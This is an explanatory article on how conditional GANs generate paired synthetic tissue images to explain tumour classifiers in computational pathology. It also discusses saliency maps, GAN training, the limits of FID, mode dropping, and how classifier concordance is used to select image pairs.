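# Explaining tumour classifiers with synthetic tissue images from conditional GANs: how it works and how far it can be trusted

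## Tumour classifiers and the kinds of explanation they are given

Computational pathology uses computer programs to study digitised tissue slides. Much of it concerns deep neural networks that classify tumours. Some of these networks name the tumour's type, as a pathologist would. Others predict a molecular state, such as the activity of certain genes, which a hospital would otherwise have to measure in a laboratory. A network can do this well even though nobody knows which visible features of the tissue its predictions depend on, and explainable AI develops techniques for finding out. One technique uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a program that learns to generate images of a chosen class. The cGAN generates the same imaginary piece of tissue under two different labels, and pathologists compare the results. Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023) applied this technique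 to tumour slides in *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*.

### From a stained slide to a prediction

A slice of tissue thin enough for a microscope is almost colourless, so a technician stains it. The standard dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest of the cell and the surrounding connective tissue pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, which can contain billions of pixels. This is far too many for an ordinary image classifier to process at once, so software cuts the image into small square tiles. The classifiers of Dolezal and colleagues used tiles 302 micrometres (299 pixels) wide, so a pixel covers about a micrometre and a cell nucleus is roughly ten pixels wide. Pathologists had outlined the tumour on each slide, and filters removed bare glass and blurred areas.

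A laboratory test or a diagnosis applies to the patient's tumour as a whole, and nobody labels its thousands of tiles individually. *Slideflow* (Dolezal, Kochanny and colleagues, 2024), which describes the group's software, sets out the usual solution. Every tile inherits the label of its slide, the network learns to predict that label from single tiles, and the prediction for a slide is the average over its tiles. An inherited label is a weak label, because a tile that contains only scar tissue is still labelled with the molecular state of the tumour around it.

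Averaging works less well when the informative features are rare. If 5 tiles in 100 show a decisive structure and score 1, while the other 95 score an uninformative 0.5, the slide scores 0.525, barely more than if no tile had been informative. The software paper acknowledges this weakness for mixed tumours and sparse features, though the approach has worked well in many applications.

Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier gives each case a score, and a user picks a cut-off above which a case counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more of the positive cases but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly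 chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dolezal and colleagues trained four classifiers and tested each on slides from a different source.

| Tumour | What the classifier predicts | Training slides | External test cases | External AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 941 | 1,306 | 0.98 (0.97–1.0) |
| Breast | Oestrogen receptor status | 1,048 | 98 | 0.81 (0.72–0.90) |
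| Head and neck | Human papillomavirus status | 362 | 405 | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) |
| Thyroid | *BRAF*-like or *RAS*-like gene expression | 369 | 134 | 0.97 (0.95–1.0) |

The breast result is the least certain of the four, since only 26 of its 98 test slides were receptor-negative.

Dye batches, staining times and scanners differ between laboratories, and a network can pick up the resulting differences in colour. If one hospital supplied most of the receptor-negative slides and stained them a little darker, darkness would predict the label in that dataset, which makes it a confounder. Stain normalisation is meant to reduce the problem by recolouring every tile towards a common reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of a tile's colours to those of the reference. The Macenko method first separates the two dyes and then rescales each. Dolezal and colleagues used a variant of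 Reinhard that skips the brightness step to save computing time. They also compared four strategies, including no normalisation, and the classifiers did about equally well on the external slides. That result is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether any of the classifiers used colour.

### Why a high score leaves a question open

An AUROC of 0.97 on tumours from another source is good evidence that some feature of the tissue correlates with the label, but it doesn't show which feature. Two networks can rank the same tumours equally well, one by the shape of the nuclei and the other by the amount of scar tissue.

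This matters less for the lung classifier, because pathologists already know what separates the two types. Adenocarcinomas form glands and squamous cell carcinomas produce keratin, so anyone who doubts the network's answer can look for these signs. Predictions of molecular labels are harder to check. Oestrogen receptor status comes from a separate staining test, and a gene expression score comes from RNA measurements. Some visible changes accompany oestrogen receptor status, but Dolezal and colleagues chose it partly because those changes are not fully known. When a network predicts such a label, a pathologist can't check the prediction against a full list of expected features. The prediction may reflect a real effect of the tumour's biology on its appearance, which would be worth knowing about, or a quirk of the dataset.

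Not everyone thinks a medical classifier needs an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent review, covers more than 100 studies. It reports that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, rated sound reference labels, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On that view, a tool that performs well in clinical trials may be used without explaining each prediction. Innani and colleagues argue that explanation isn't always required but contributes a good deal to trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions. Even if the panel is right, explanations are useful in research, where the aim is to learn what a molecular state looks like.

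### Local and global, plausible and faithful

A local explanation concerns one prediction for one image, such as why the classifier gave a tile a particular score. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* reserves "global" for insight into the inner workings that makes the whole model transparent. Innani and colleagues use it more loosely, for any account of how a model behaves across a cohort or population. Synthetic tissue images are global explanations only in the looser sense, because they show the features associated with each class across a dataset but don't reveal the network's internal computation.

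It is also a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the classifier is finished. The alternative is to build a model that people can interpret directly, such as one that first estimates how many glands have fused and then derives a tumour grade from that estimate. Such models need experts to label the intermediate features, which they can't do when nobody knows which features are relevant.

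Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a more important distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a language system with an extra component that explains its decisions and is trained on explanations written by humans. The component will produce text that sounds right, but nothing ties that text to how the system reached its decision. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

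Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction for tissue images, between causal validity and causability. An explanation has causal validity if altering the feature it picks out changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist understand the output in a clinically meaningful way. Suppose a heatmap for a prostate tumour highlights cribriform glands (glands riddled with holes, a recognised sign of aggressive disease). A pathologist would find this convincing. But if covering those glands leaves the prediction unchanged, the explanation lacks causal validity, because the classifier is relying on something else.

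Innani and colleagues give too little credit to the reverse case, assigning zero causability to an explanation that points to slide edges, folds in the tissue or a scanner's colour cast. If such an explanation is faithful, it may be the most valuable kind for someone checking a classifier, because it exposes a fault that the accuracy figures did not show. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends heatmaps for this purpose, though it notes that they don't fully represent how a model reaches its decision.

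Plausibility is easy to measure by asking an expert, but faithfulness is much harder because nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Saliency maps on the thyroid classifier

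The most common explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, overlays that mark the parts of an image likely to have mattered for the prediction. Each map explains the prediction for only one image. Dolezal and colleagues tried several kinds of saliency map on their thyroid classifier before arguing for synthetic tissue images.

That classifier predicts the *BRAF–RAS* score, which summarises a tumour's gene expression as a number from −1 to +1. Tumours near −1 resemble those with the V600E mutation in the gene *BRAF*, and tumours near +1 resemble those with mutations in the *RAS* genes. The score helps to separate papillary thyroid carcinoma, which is malignant, from NIFTP, a low-risk growth. Even experienced pathologists find the two hard to tell apart.

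The simplest saliency map, the plain or "vanilla" gradient, records how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM applies gradients to the feature maps of an inner layer of the network, which have far fewer cells than the image has pixels. XRAI scores whole regions. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image with a baseline that is supposed to carry no information, often an all-black picture. With F for the classifier's score, x for the tile and x′ for the baseline, the value for pixel i is

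$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer fades the tile in from the baseline in small steps. At each step it records how strongly the score responds to each pixel, then it multiplies each pixel's average response by that pixel's difference from the baseline. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring this approximation within 5% of the true integral. The results for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in score between the tile and the baseline.

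The choice of baseline remains an open problem, and it matters for stained tissue. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a value of zero, whatever its role in the classification. With a black baseline, darker pixels have a smaller factor in front of the integral, and dark nuclei are among the things pathologists look for.

On the thyroid classifier, Grad-CAM, XRAI and plain gradients produced coarse maps that Dolezal and colleagues considered of little use. Integrated gradients and two of its variants gave finer maps that largely agreed with one another. The team then randomly chose twelve tiles that the classifier had predicted correctly, six *BRAF*-like and six *RAS*-like, and reviewed their integrated-gradients maps with two specialist pathologists. In the *BRAF*-like tiles, the maps highlighted wrinkled and irregular nuclei, dense pink cytoplasm and apoptotic bodies, the remains of dying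 cells. In the *RAS*-like tiles, they highlighted the outlines between follicles, the round sacs that make up thyroid tissue. All of these features are known to be associated with the score.

The maps showed larger and more diffuse features poorly. One *BRAF*-like tile contained papillae, the finger-like projections that give papillary carcinoma its name, but its map marked the nuclear membranes without showing the papillary structure. The maps also revealed little about the stroma (the supporting tissue) or colloid, the protein-rich material inside the follicles. They highlighted some structures in both classes, including nuclear membranes and inflammatory cells, which left the pathologists unsure which class these features indicated.

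This pattern is unsurprising, because a papilla is an arrangement of many cells and a single pixel can't show one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between input features. A highlighted nucleus is also ambiguous, because the map shows where it is but not whether its size, colour or outline changed the score.

Still, the comparison used only twelve tiles from the training data and illustrated the coarse methods on a single image. More importantly, the pathologists judged the maps against what they knew about thyroid tumours, which tests only whether the maps are plausible. If a map leaves the colloid dark, the comparison cannot show whether the method missed something the classifier uses or the classifier does not use colloid at all. Researchers have devised sanity checks that test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has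 learned. When nobody knows what a molecular state looks like, even plausibility is hard to judge, and *Decoding pathology* warns that pathologists reading such maps tend to confirm what they already expected.

### From where to what

Other techniques describe features rather than locations. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for example, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept such as necrosis (dead tissue). Someone has to choose the concept in advance and collect example images of it, so the method can't find a feature that nobody thought of.

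Counterfactual images avoid that requirement. A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered to see which change alters the prediction. Innani and colleagues place counterfactuals among the example-based methods, alongside typical cases that stand for a class, and recommend them for finding out what flips a prediction. They caution that realistic tissue is hard to generate and that edits may introduce artefacts or break biological constraints. Their review is somewhat inconsistent about clinical use, describing counterfactuals as unsuitable for deployment so far but also listing them among the methods to prioritise in routine diagnosis. The first judgement fits the evidence better, since the review's table of studies has only one entry for counterfactuals, on gastrointestinal tissue. That work was then a preprint and has since appeared in a journal as Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues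 (2026), *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*.

Synthetic tissue from a cGAN fits awkwardly into this scheme, and the review has no category for it. A pair of images that differ only in their label resembles a counterfactual, but the pair isn't based on a real tile and there is no individual prediction to explain. The review cites the 2023 paper as an example of noise reduction in saliency maps and wrongly describes the thyroid tumours as prostate cancer.

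Dolezal and colleagues present their method as a complement to saliency maps, suited to a different question: "what image features are associated with each class?" For the thyroid classifier, that means asking whether *BRAF*-like tissue tends to have more papillae, denser stroma or darker colloid than *RAS*-like tissue. A viewer can see these differences by comparing two whole images, but a map of important pixels shows them poorly.

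## How a conditional GAN learns to draw tissue for a given label

To compare two classes of tumour, a pathologist needs images of tissue that differ in their label and as little else as possible. Pairs of real slides don't meet this need, because any two tumours also differ in many ways unrelated to the label. A conditional GAN can generate pairs that come closer, but its training doesn't guarantee that only the relevant features will change.

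A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator scores images and is trained to score real ones high and generated ones low. A conditional GAN adds class information so that one generator can produce images of several classes (Tschuchnig, Oostingh and Gadermayr, 2020, *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Pathology*).

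### One step of training

The lung model has two labels, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. At each training step, the software draws a batch of seeds, which are vectors of random numbers, and pairs each seed with a label. The generator computes a tile from each seed and its label. The discriminator scores each synthetic tile together with its label, and also scores a batch of real tiles, each with the label of its slide. The software then adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the scores of the real tiles and lower those of the synthetic ones. It adjusts the generator's weights to raise the scores of the synthetic tiles.

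The generator learns about tissue only from the gradient of the discriminator's score, which indicates how the score would change if each pixel of the synthetic tile changed. It never receives a real tile. Dolezal and colleagues trained the tumour classifier separately on the same slides and did not use it to train the generator, whereas some later methods do.

For the generator and discriminator they used StyleGAN2, a design that Karras and colleagues published in 2020, through their own software, Slideflow. Slideflow is an open-source Python package that covers the whole route from cutting up slides to training and explaining a classifier. According to Dolezal and colleagues in the Slideflow paper, it keeps StyleGAN2's original architecture and training procedure. Write z for the seed, c for the label, x for a real tile, G for the generator and D for the discriminator's score. Training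 the discriminator means minimising

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{D(G(z,c),\,c)}\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-D(x,c)}\big)\Big] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\lVert\nabla_x D(x,c)\rVert^2\Big]$$

and training the generator means minimising

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-D(G(z,c),\,c)}\big)\Big]$$

E is an average over many seeds or tiles. If a synthetic tile scores −1, the generator's loss on it is about 1.31. An adjustment that raises the score to 0 lowers the loss to about 0.69.

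The last term of the discriminator's loss is the R1 penalty, which is large when a tiny change to the pixels of a real tile would change the tile's score sharply. Without such a penalty, the discriminator's score can become so steep that the generator overshoots at each update, and the two networks may circle a good solution without settling on it. Dolezal and colleagues set the penalty's weight, γ, to 1.6384 for all their models. The default rule in NVIDIA's StyleGAN2 training script (0.0002 times the number of pixels, divided by the batch size) gives exactly this value for 512 × 512-pixel tiles in batches of 32, so the team presumably did not tune it for tissue.

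It helps to know what this contest would lead to if it worked perfectly. For a fixed generator, and leaving the R1 penalty aside, the best possible discriminator gives the score

$$D^*(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}$$

where p(x|c) is the frequency of tiles like x among real tiles with label c, and q(x|c) is their frequency among synthetic tiles with that label. A generator that matched the real tiles of each class exactly would bring this score to zero everywhere. But the real tiles have weak labels, so a perfect generator would sometimes draw plain scar tissue under the label "squamous". Dolezal and colleagues make the same point about normal tissue, pen marks and blurred areas. Their generators learn to draw whatever the training set contains, informative or not.

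### From seed and label to a tile

In NVIDIA's (2021) StyleGAN2 code, a small layer first converts the label into a class embedding, a vector whose values are learned along with the network's other weights. The code rescales the seed and the class embedding to the same magnitude and joins them end to end. Eight layers, called the mapping network, then convert the joined vector into a new vector, w. For a 512-pixel tile, the code makes 16 copies of w and passes them to the layers that draw the image.

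The picture itself starts from a learned grid of 4 × 4 cells, which is the same for every seed and every label. Convolutional layers transform the grid and double its resolution again and again, to 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and so on up to 512 × 512. Each layer has its own linear transformation, which turns its copy of w into a style vector s. This vector has one number for each channel, or feature map, that enters the layer, and these numbers rescale the layer's filters. If k is the original filter from input channel i to output channel o, and p runs over the positions within the filter, most layers use

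$$k'_{oip} = \frac{s_i\,k_{oip}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}\left(s_i\,k_{oip}\right)^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large value of s for some channel makes that channel count for more in the result, while the division keeps the overall strength of the output steady. Suppose that one channel in the lung model has come to encode the pink whorls of keratin. The label "squamous" can then raise that channel's number and the label "adenocarcinoma" can lower it. Because the early layers work on coarse grids and the late ones on fine grids, researchers can also give different labels to different layers.

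Dolezal and colleagues describe the class embedding as passing to each layer of the network. In NVIDIA's code, the mapping network first mixes the embedding with the seed, so the embedding reaches the layers only indirectly. The team modified StyleGAN2 slightly to make it easier to move between embeddings, but the embedding still seems to reach the layers this way. The histox library appears to be a renamed copy of Slideflow, and its manual, *Generative Networks (GANs)*, still uses the old name in places. The histox code keeps one embedding per class and feeds it to the generator together with the seed.

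Because of this mixing, switching the label changes w by an amount that depends on the seed, so the same switch can add papillae to one tile and do little more than darken another. Neither loss compares the two images made from one seed, so each image only has to resemble real tiles of its own class. The two usually share a layout because they start from the same random numbers and pass through the same weights, but the losses don't reward leaving unrelated features unchanged. Dolezal and colleagues acknowledge that the images in a pair sometimes differ markedly.

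StyleGAN2 adds random noise inside its layers to vary the fine detail. If the noise changed between the two images in a pair, they would differ in ways unrelated to the label. By default, histox removes this source of differences by keeping the noise constant.

The discriminator instead reduces the tile to a vector of features, converts the label into a vector of the same length, multiplies the two element by element and sums the products to get the score. StyleGAN2's discriminator doesn't output a class, and the model has no extra classification loss, although Tschuchnig and colleagues describe conditional GANs as having one. The score reflects only how real a tile looks for the label supplied with it. If the tiles of two classes look mostly alike, the label has little effect on the score, and training pushes the generator only weakly to draw them differently.

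### The four tissue models

Dolezal and colleagues trained a separate cGAN for each tumour type. For lung, breast and thyroid, they cut 512-pixel tiles from the tumour regions that pathologists had outlined. They did not stain-normalise any of the cGANs' training tiles, because they wanted to keep the images varied and avoid showing pathologists the odd colours that normalisation can produce. The classifiers worked on normalised tiles, so the generator can learn a staining difference between two classes even if normalisation removes it from the classifier's input.

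| cGAN | Tile width | Training images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 400 μm | 25 million | 3.67 |
| Breast | 400 μm | 10 million | 4.46 |
| Thyroid | 302 μm | 12.7 million | 5.19 |
| Head and neck | not described | not described | 7.35 |

The training images include repeated tiles because the software goes through the same slides many times. With batches of 32, the lung run took about 780,000 steps on four high-end graphics processors. The team stopped the thyroid run at 12.7 million images because the model diverged with further training, meaning that the balance between generator and discriminator broke down and the images deteriorated.

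All the runs used StyleGAN2's augmentations, in which the software applies random changes, such as flips and colour shifts, to both real and synthetic tiles before the discriminator scores them. This makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise a small training set. But if the changes are too frequent, the generator can begin to reproduce them, and in stained tissue an artificial colour shift would look like a difference in staining.

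The synthetic tiles have a higher resolution than the images the classifiers receive. A pixel covers about 0.8 micrometres in the lung and breast models and 0.6 in the thyroid model, compared with about one micrometre for the classifiers. The synthetic tiles are therefore shrunk before classification, and a pathologist who views one at full size may notice fine detail, for instance in the chromatin of a nucleus, that is blurred in the classifier's input.

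The lung, breast and thyroid models are publicly available, so other groups can generate their own pairs without training the models again. The *Lung Adeno/Squam GAN v1 Model Card* states that the lung model is for research.

### What the Fréchet Inception Distance measures

The last column of the table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, software passes real and synthetic images through Inception-v3, a network that learned to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then compares the averages μ and the covariance matrices Σ of these features in the real set (r) and the synthetic set (s):

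$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2\big(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, this would reduce to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Blurry or distorted images shift the averages. If a generator produces too many similar images, their spread shrinks.

Dolezal and colleagues chose the FID because it responds to changes in the distribution of images and agrees with human evaluation. For comparison, they cite values of 3 to 6 for the best models in the StyleGAN papers, and three of their own four cGANs fall in that range. The comparison is loose because the StyleGAN papers deal mainly with photographs of subjects such as faces and animals, and the FID depends heavily on the kind of image.

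Another problem with FID is that its features come from photographs. Features that help to distinguish dog breeds and vehicles may capture a change in a tile's overall texture or colour, but there is no particular reason to expect them to capture a subtle change in chromatin. A low FID shows that synthetic tissue resembles real tissue in the respects that matter for recognising everyday objects, but not necessarily in the other respects that matter to a pathologist.

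The choice of real images also biases the FID in the generator's favour. Dolezal and colleagues compared 50,000 synthetic tiles with the full set of real tiles used to train the generator. This is common practice, but a generator that had only memorised its training tiles would get an excellent FID.

The FID's most serious weakness for judging a cGAN meant to explain a classifier is that it doesn't use labels, though Tschuchnig and colleagues count this as an advantage. Suppose the breast model ignored the label and drew the same mixture of tissue for receptor-positive and receptor-negative tumours. If that mixture matched the dataset as a whole, the FID would be close to zero, but the image pairs would show nothing about oestrogen receptors. A separate FID for each class would expose a fault this large, but Dolezal and colleagues report one figure per model.

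### Features that the generator leaves out

A generator can also produce excellent images of most of what is in its training set and omit the rest, which researchers call mode dropping. The formula for the best discriminator shows why training does so little to prevent this. Suppose one real tile in 100 contains a giant tumour cell and the generator never draws one. All other tiles are then slightly too common among the synthetic images, by a factor of 1/0.99, and the best discriminator gives them a score of log 0.99, or about −0.01, which is hardly any penalty. Drawing a difficult structure like this badly would bring a much larger penalty, because those tiles would look obviously synthetic and score far below zero.

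StyleGAN2 partly guards against a lack of variety in the generated tiles. In NVIDIA's code, the discriminator by default receives a measure of how much the images in a group of four differ from one another, so a generator that keeps producing nearly the same tile will get low scores. But the measure barely changes if the generator never draws a structure that occurs in one tile in 100, because most groups of four real tiles don't contain that structure either.

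The FID is no better at detecting the omission. If giant cells shift one feature by three standard deviations, leaving them out would change that feature's average by 0.03 standard deviations and its spread by about 0.04. This would raise the FID about as much as shifting the feature by a twentieth of a standard deviation in every tile, which a faint difference in colour could cause.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) introduced a way to find such omissions. Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object, on real and generated pictures and compared how much of each type appeared. A GAN trained on pictures of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. The researchers then looked for the closest picture the generator could produce to each of a set of real photographs. When a photograph contained a person, the reconstruction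 could show plausible scenery instead. Someone who saw only the generated pictures would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The same comparison should be possible for tissue, with counts of lymphocytes, dividing cells or glands in place of people and cars, and Slideflow already includes a tool that outlines individual cells. Dolezal and colleagues do not report such counts, but they asked pathologists to assess the realism and variety of at least 50 synthetic images per model. This would reveal a generator that repeats itself but not one that omits something rare. If a structure occurs in 1% of tiles, even a random sample of 50 real tiles has a 61% chance of not containing it.

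This limits what one can infer from image pairs. If the thyroid classifier relied on a structure that the generator never draws, no pair could show it, and pathologists would see only the other differences. So a feature's absence from the pairs is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. Omissions can also exaggerate real differences or create false ones, for example if the generator draws lymphocytes under one label but not the other. Omissions seem more likely in the class with fewer examples. In the breast data, 228 slides came from receptor-negative tumours and 820 from receptor-positive ones, so the generator had much less material from which to learn the rarer features of receptor-negative tissue.

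### Whether synthetic tissue retains the label

GANs could draw convincing tumour tissue before anyone used them to explain classifiers. Quiros and colleagues built PathologyGAN, which added a mapping network like StyleGAN's and learned from tumour tiles without any class labels. Even so, tiles with few cancer cells came from different regions of its internal space than tiles with many, and moving between regions changed the tissue gradually. This suggested that a GAN can pick up biologically meaningful variation by itself. However, anyone trained in pathology can see how many cancer cells a tile contains, whereas a molecular state may leave much fainter traces.

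In *Deep learning detects genetic alterations in cancer histology generated by adversarial networks*, Krause, Grabsch, Kloor and colleagues (2021) tested whether a cGAN preserves traces of that kind. They studied microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. In this genetic condition, short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell's repair system is faulty. They trained the cGAN on images from two groups of 256 and 1,457 patients, then used it to produce 10,000 synthetic images with and without the instability. Trained observers in a blinded study considered the images realistic.

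The researchers then trained a classifier for microsatellite instability on synthetic images alone and tested it on real tissue from 142 held-out patients. If the generator had ignored the label, this classifier could only have guessed, with an AUROC of around 0.5. It reached 0.743, with an interval of 0.658 to 0.801. Classifiers trained on real images reached 0.742 for the smaller group and 0.757 for the larger one, and a classifier trained on a combination of real and synthetic images reached 0.777.

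Krause and colleagues conclude that synthetic images retain information about genetic alterations and that classifiers trained on them are non-inferior to those trained on real ones. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is less certain because, with 142 patients, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate loss in performance. The gain from combining real and synthetic images is also small compared with these intervals.

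This experiment tests what the FID misses, because it fails if the labels of the generated images mean nothing. However, it doesn't identify which features carry the information. Microsatellite instability often occurs with abundant mucus and many lymphocytes, and a generator that drew only one of these correctly might still produce images from which a classifier could learn. The signal could even come from staining, if staining differed between the groups in both the training and the test slides. Dolezal and colleagues did the reverse, using classifiers trained on real tiles to classify synthetic ones.

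## How the classifier chooses which synthetic images count as explanations

A trained cGAN can produce any number of image pairs, but many of them show nothing relevant to the label. Dolezal and colleagues therefore ran the tumour classifier on both images of every pair and kept the pairs for which its predictions matched the labels given to the generator. They call this agreement classifier concordance. The classifier is not used to generate the images, so only this filter ties the pairs to a particular classifier. Without it, the pairs would show only what the generator had learned about the two kinds of tumour.

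### The selection step by step

For the lung model, the procedure for one seed runs as follows.

1. The generator draws two tiles from the seed, one with the label "adenocarcinoma" and one with the label "squamous".
2. The software cuts the central part out of each tile, so that it covers the same width of tissue as the tiles the classifier was trained on.
3. It shrinks this central part to the classifier's input size of 299 × 299 pixels.
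4. It stain-normalises the result with the same variant of the Reinhard method as in the classifier's training.
5. The classifier computes a prediction for each of the two images.
6. The software compares the predictions with the labels and records the seed as strongly concordant, weakly concordant or non-concordant.

The lung classifier outputs a softmax value between 0 and 1 for each of the two classes, and the values add up to 1. It predicts the class with the larger value. Dolezal and colleagues count a prediction as strong if that value is above 0.75 and weak if it is below. The thyroid classifier estimates the *BRAF–RAS* score instead, so they split its predictions at 0 and count those below −0.5 or above 0.5 as strong. A seed is strongly concordant if both predictions match their labels and both are strong. It is weakly concordant if both match but at least one is weak. If either prediction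 contradicts its label, the seed is non-concordant.

Suppose the adenocarcinoma tile scores 0.97 for adenocarcinoma. The seed is strongly concordant if the squamous tile scores 0.80 for squamous, weakly concordant if it scores 0.60, and non-concordant if it scores 0.45. In the last case the seed is non-concordant even though switching the label raised the squamous score from 0.03 to 0.45.

The rule depends on where the two predictions fall, not on the distance between them. A thyroid pair that goes from −0.9 to −0.1 is non-concordant, while one that goes from −0.05 to +0.05 is weakly concordant, although its shift is only an eighth as large. Requiring strong predictions removes such trivial shifts, because a strongly concordant thyroid pair must differ by more than 1 on a scale that is only 2 wide. But a feature that reliably moves the score by 0.3 can't produce a strongly concordant pair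 by itself. It can appear in one only if something else in the tile also changes the score, which makes it harder for a viewer to tell which change mattered.

"Strong" also means something different for the thyroid model. A thyroid prediction of −0.8 is an estimate of gene expression, whereas a softmax value of 0.9 shows how decisively the network favours one class. Neural networks often produce extreme softmax values even when they are wrong, so the share of strong pairs is a poor way to compare the thyroid model with the others.

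### Why some pairs have to go

The filter is used because weak labels lead the generator to draw some uninformative tiles under both labels. A pair of such tiles gives a pathologist nothing useful to compare. A classifier that works well should give both images similar predictions, so the filter will drop the pair. Dolezal and colleagues describe the remaining pairs as "enriched" for differences related to the label. That wording is suitably modest, since some of the strongly concordant lung pairs contained no tumour.

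According to a comment in the histox code, even a perfect generator and a perfect classifier would not agree on every seed, because both classes include background and other tissue not specific to either. So the ideal concordance rate is below 100%, and nobody knows how far below for a given set of slides.

The histox manual describes another way to deal with uninformative tiles, which is to train a cGAN on labels for individual tiles, taken from regions that someone has outlined on the slides. This should leave fewer useless pairs, but the person drawing the outlines must know which regions show the class, so the method cannot be used for a molecular state whose visible effects are unknown.

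The filter avoids this problem by treating anything that changes the classifier's prediction as informative. If the classifier responds to a staining artefact, the filter will favour pairs that show the artefact. This is useful for checking the classifier, but it could mislead someone trying to learn what the molecular state looks like.

### How often the predictions matched the labels

Dolezal and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 seeds for each of their four models.

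| Model | Strongly concordant | Weakly concordant | Non-concordant | Concordant in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 31.1% | 27.0% | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| Breast | 25.9% | 10.0% | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Head and neck | 33.6% | 23.9% | 42.6% | 57.5% |
| Thyroid | 41.2% | 36.2% | 22.6% | 77.4% |

The breast model did much worse than the others, perhaps because its generator learned too little from the 228 receptor-negative slides, or because oestrogen receptor status doesn't affect how most tiles look. The classifier's weakness doesn't explain the gap, because the head and neck classifier was hardly better (an AUROC of 0.83 on external slides, against 0.81 for breast) and its model still reached 57.5%. Image quality doesn't explain the order either, since the head and neck generator had the worst FID of the four. The concordance rate depends on the generator, the classifier and the tissue, so a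 low rate doesn't show which of them caused it.

Strong pairs also made up 72% of the breast model's concordant pairs, compared with 53% to 58% for the other three models. This could be because the breast classifier tends to give extreme predictions whether or not it is right. If so, the 0.75 threshold would be easy to meet, and strong concordance would mean less for breast than for lung.

An earlier preprint by Dolezal and colleagues gave the same shares for lung, breast and thyroid, identical to the decimal, but its AUROCs for lung and thyroid differ slightly from those in the published paper. Either the team evaluated the same classifiers differently, or it retrained them and kept the old concordance figures. The preprint's description of the selection also omits stain normalisation. Since the shares are identical, the team probably used this step but didn't describe it.

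### How much agreement to expect by chance

A concordance rate of 35.9% is hard to judge without knowing the rate expected if the labels made no difference. Dolezal and colleagues don't give that baseline. The calculations below are not from their paper and use only the shares in the table.

Suppose that the label given to the breast generator has no effect on the classifier's predictions, and that the two predictions for a seed are independent of each other. Let p be the share of synthetic tiles that the classifier calls receptor-positive. A seed is concordant if the tile labelled negative gets a negative prediction and the tile labelled positive gets a positive one, so

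$$P(\text{concordant}) = (1-p)\,p \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The rate is highest, at 25%, when the classifier labels half of the tiles positive. If it labelled 80% of them positive, the rate would be 16%.

Even 25% is probably too high. A seed is concordant only if its two images get opposite predictions. The two images usually share a layout, so whatever pushes one prediction towards "positive" will often do the same to the other, which makes opposite predictions rarer. If the generator ignored the label completely and the noise inside its layers stayed fixed, the two images would be identical and no seed would be concordant.

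A classifier that tossed a coin for every tile would reach 25%. All four models exceed that, and the thyroid model reaches about three times as much. The breast model's 35.9% is too high to be explained by sampling error, which is only about three percentage points either way with 1,000 seeds. But it is only 11 points above the coin-toss rate, so the result is much weaker than it looks.

### Reversed pairs

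A seed can be non-concordant in two ways. The classifier can give both images the same prediction, which is probably the more common outcome, or it can get both wrong, predicting positive for the tile labelled negative and negative for the tile labelled positive. Unfortunately, the published shares don't separate these reversed pairs from the rest. Reversed pairs are the natural comparison for concordant ones because, if the label had no effect on the predictions, both kinds would be equally common, whether or not the two predictions for a seed were independent.

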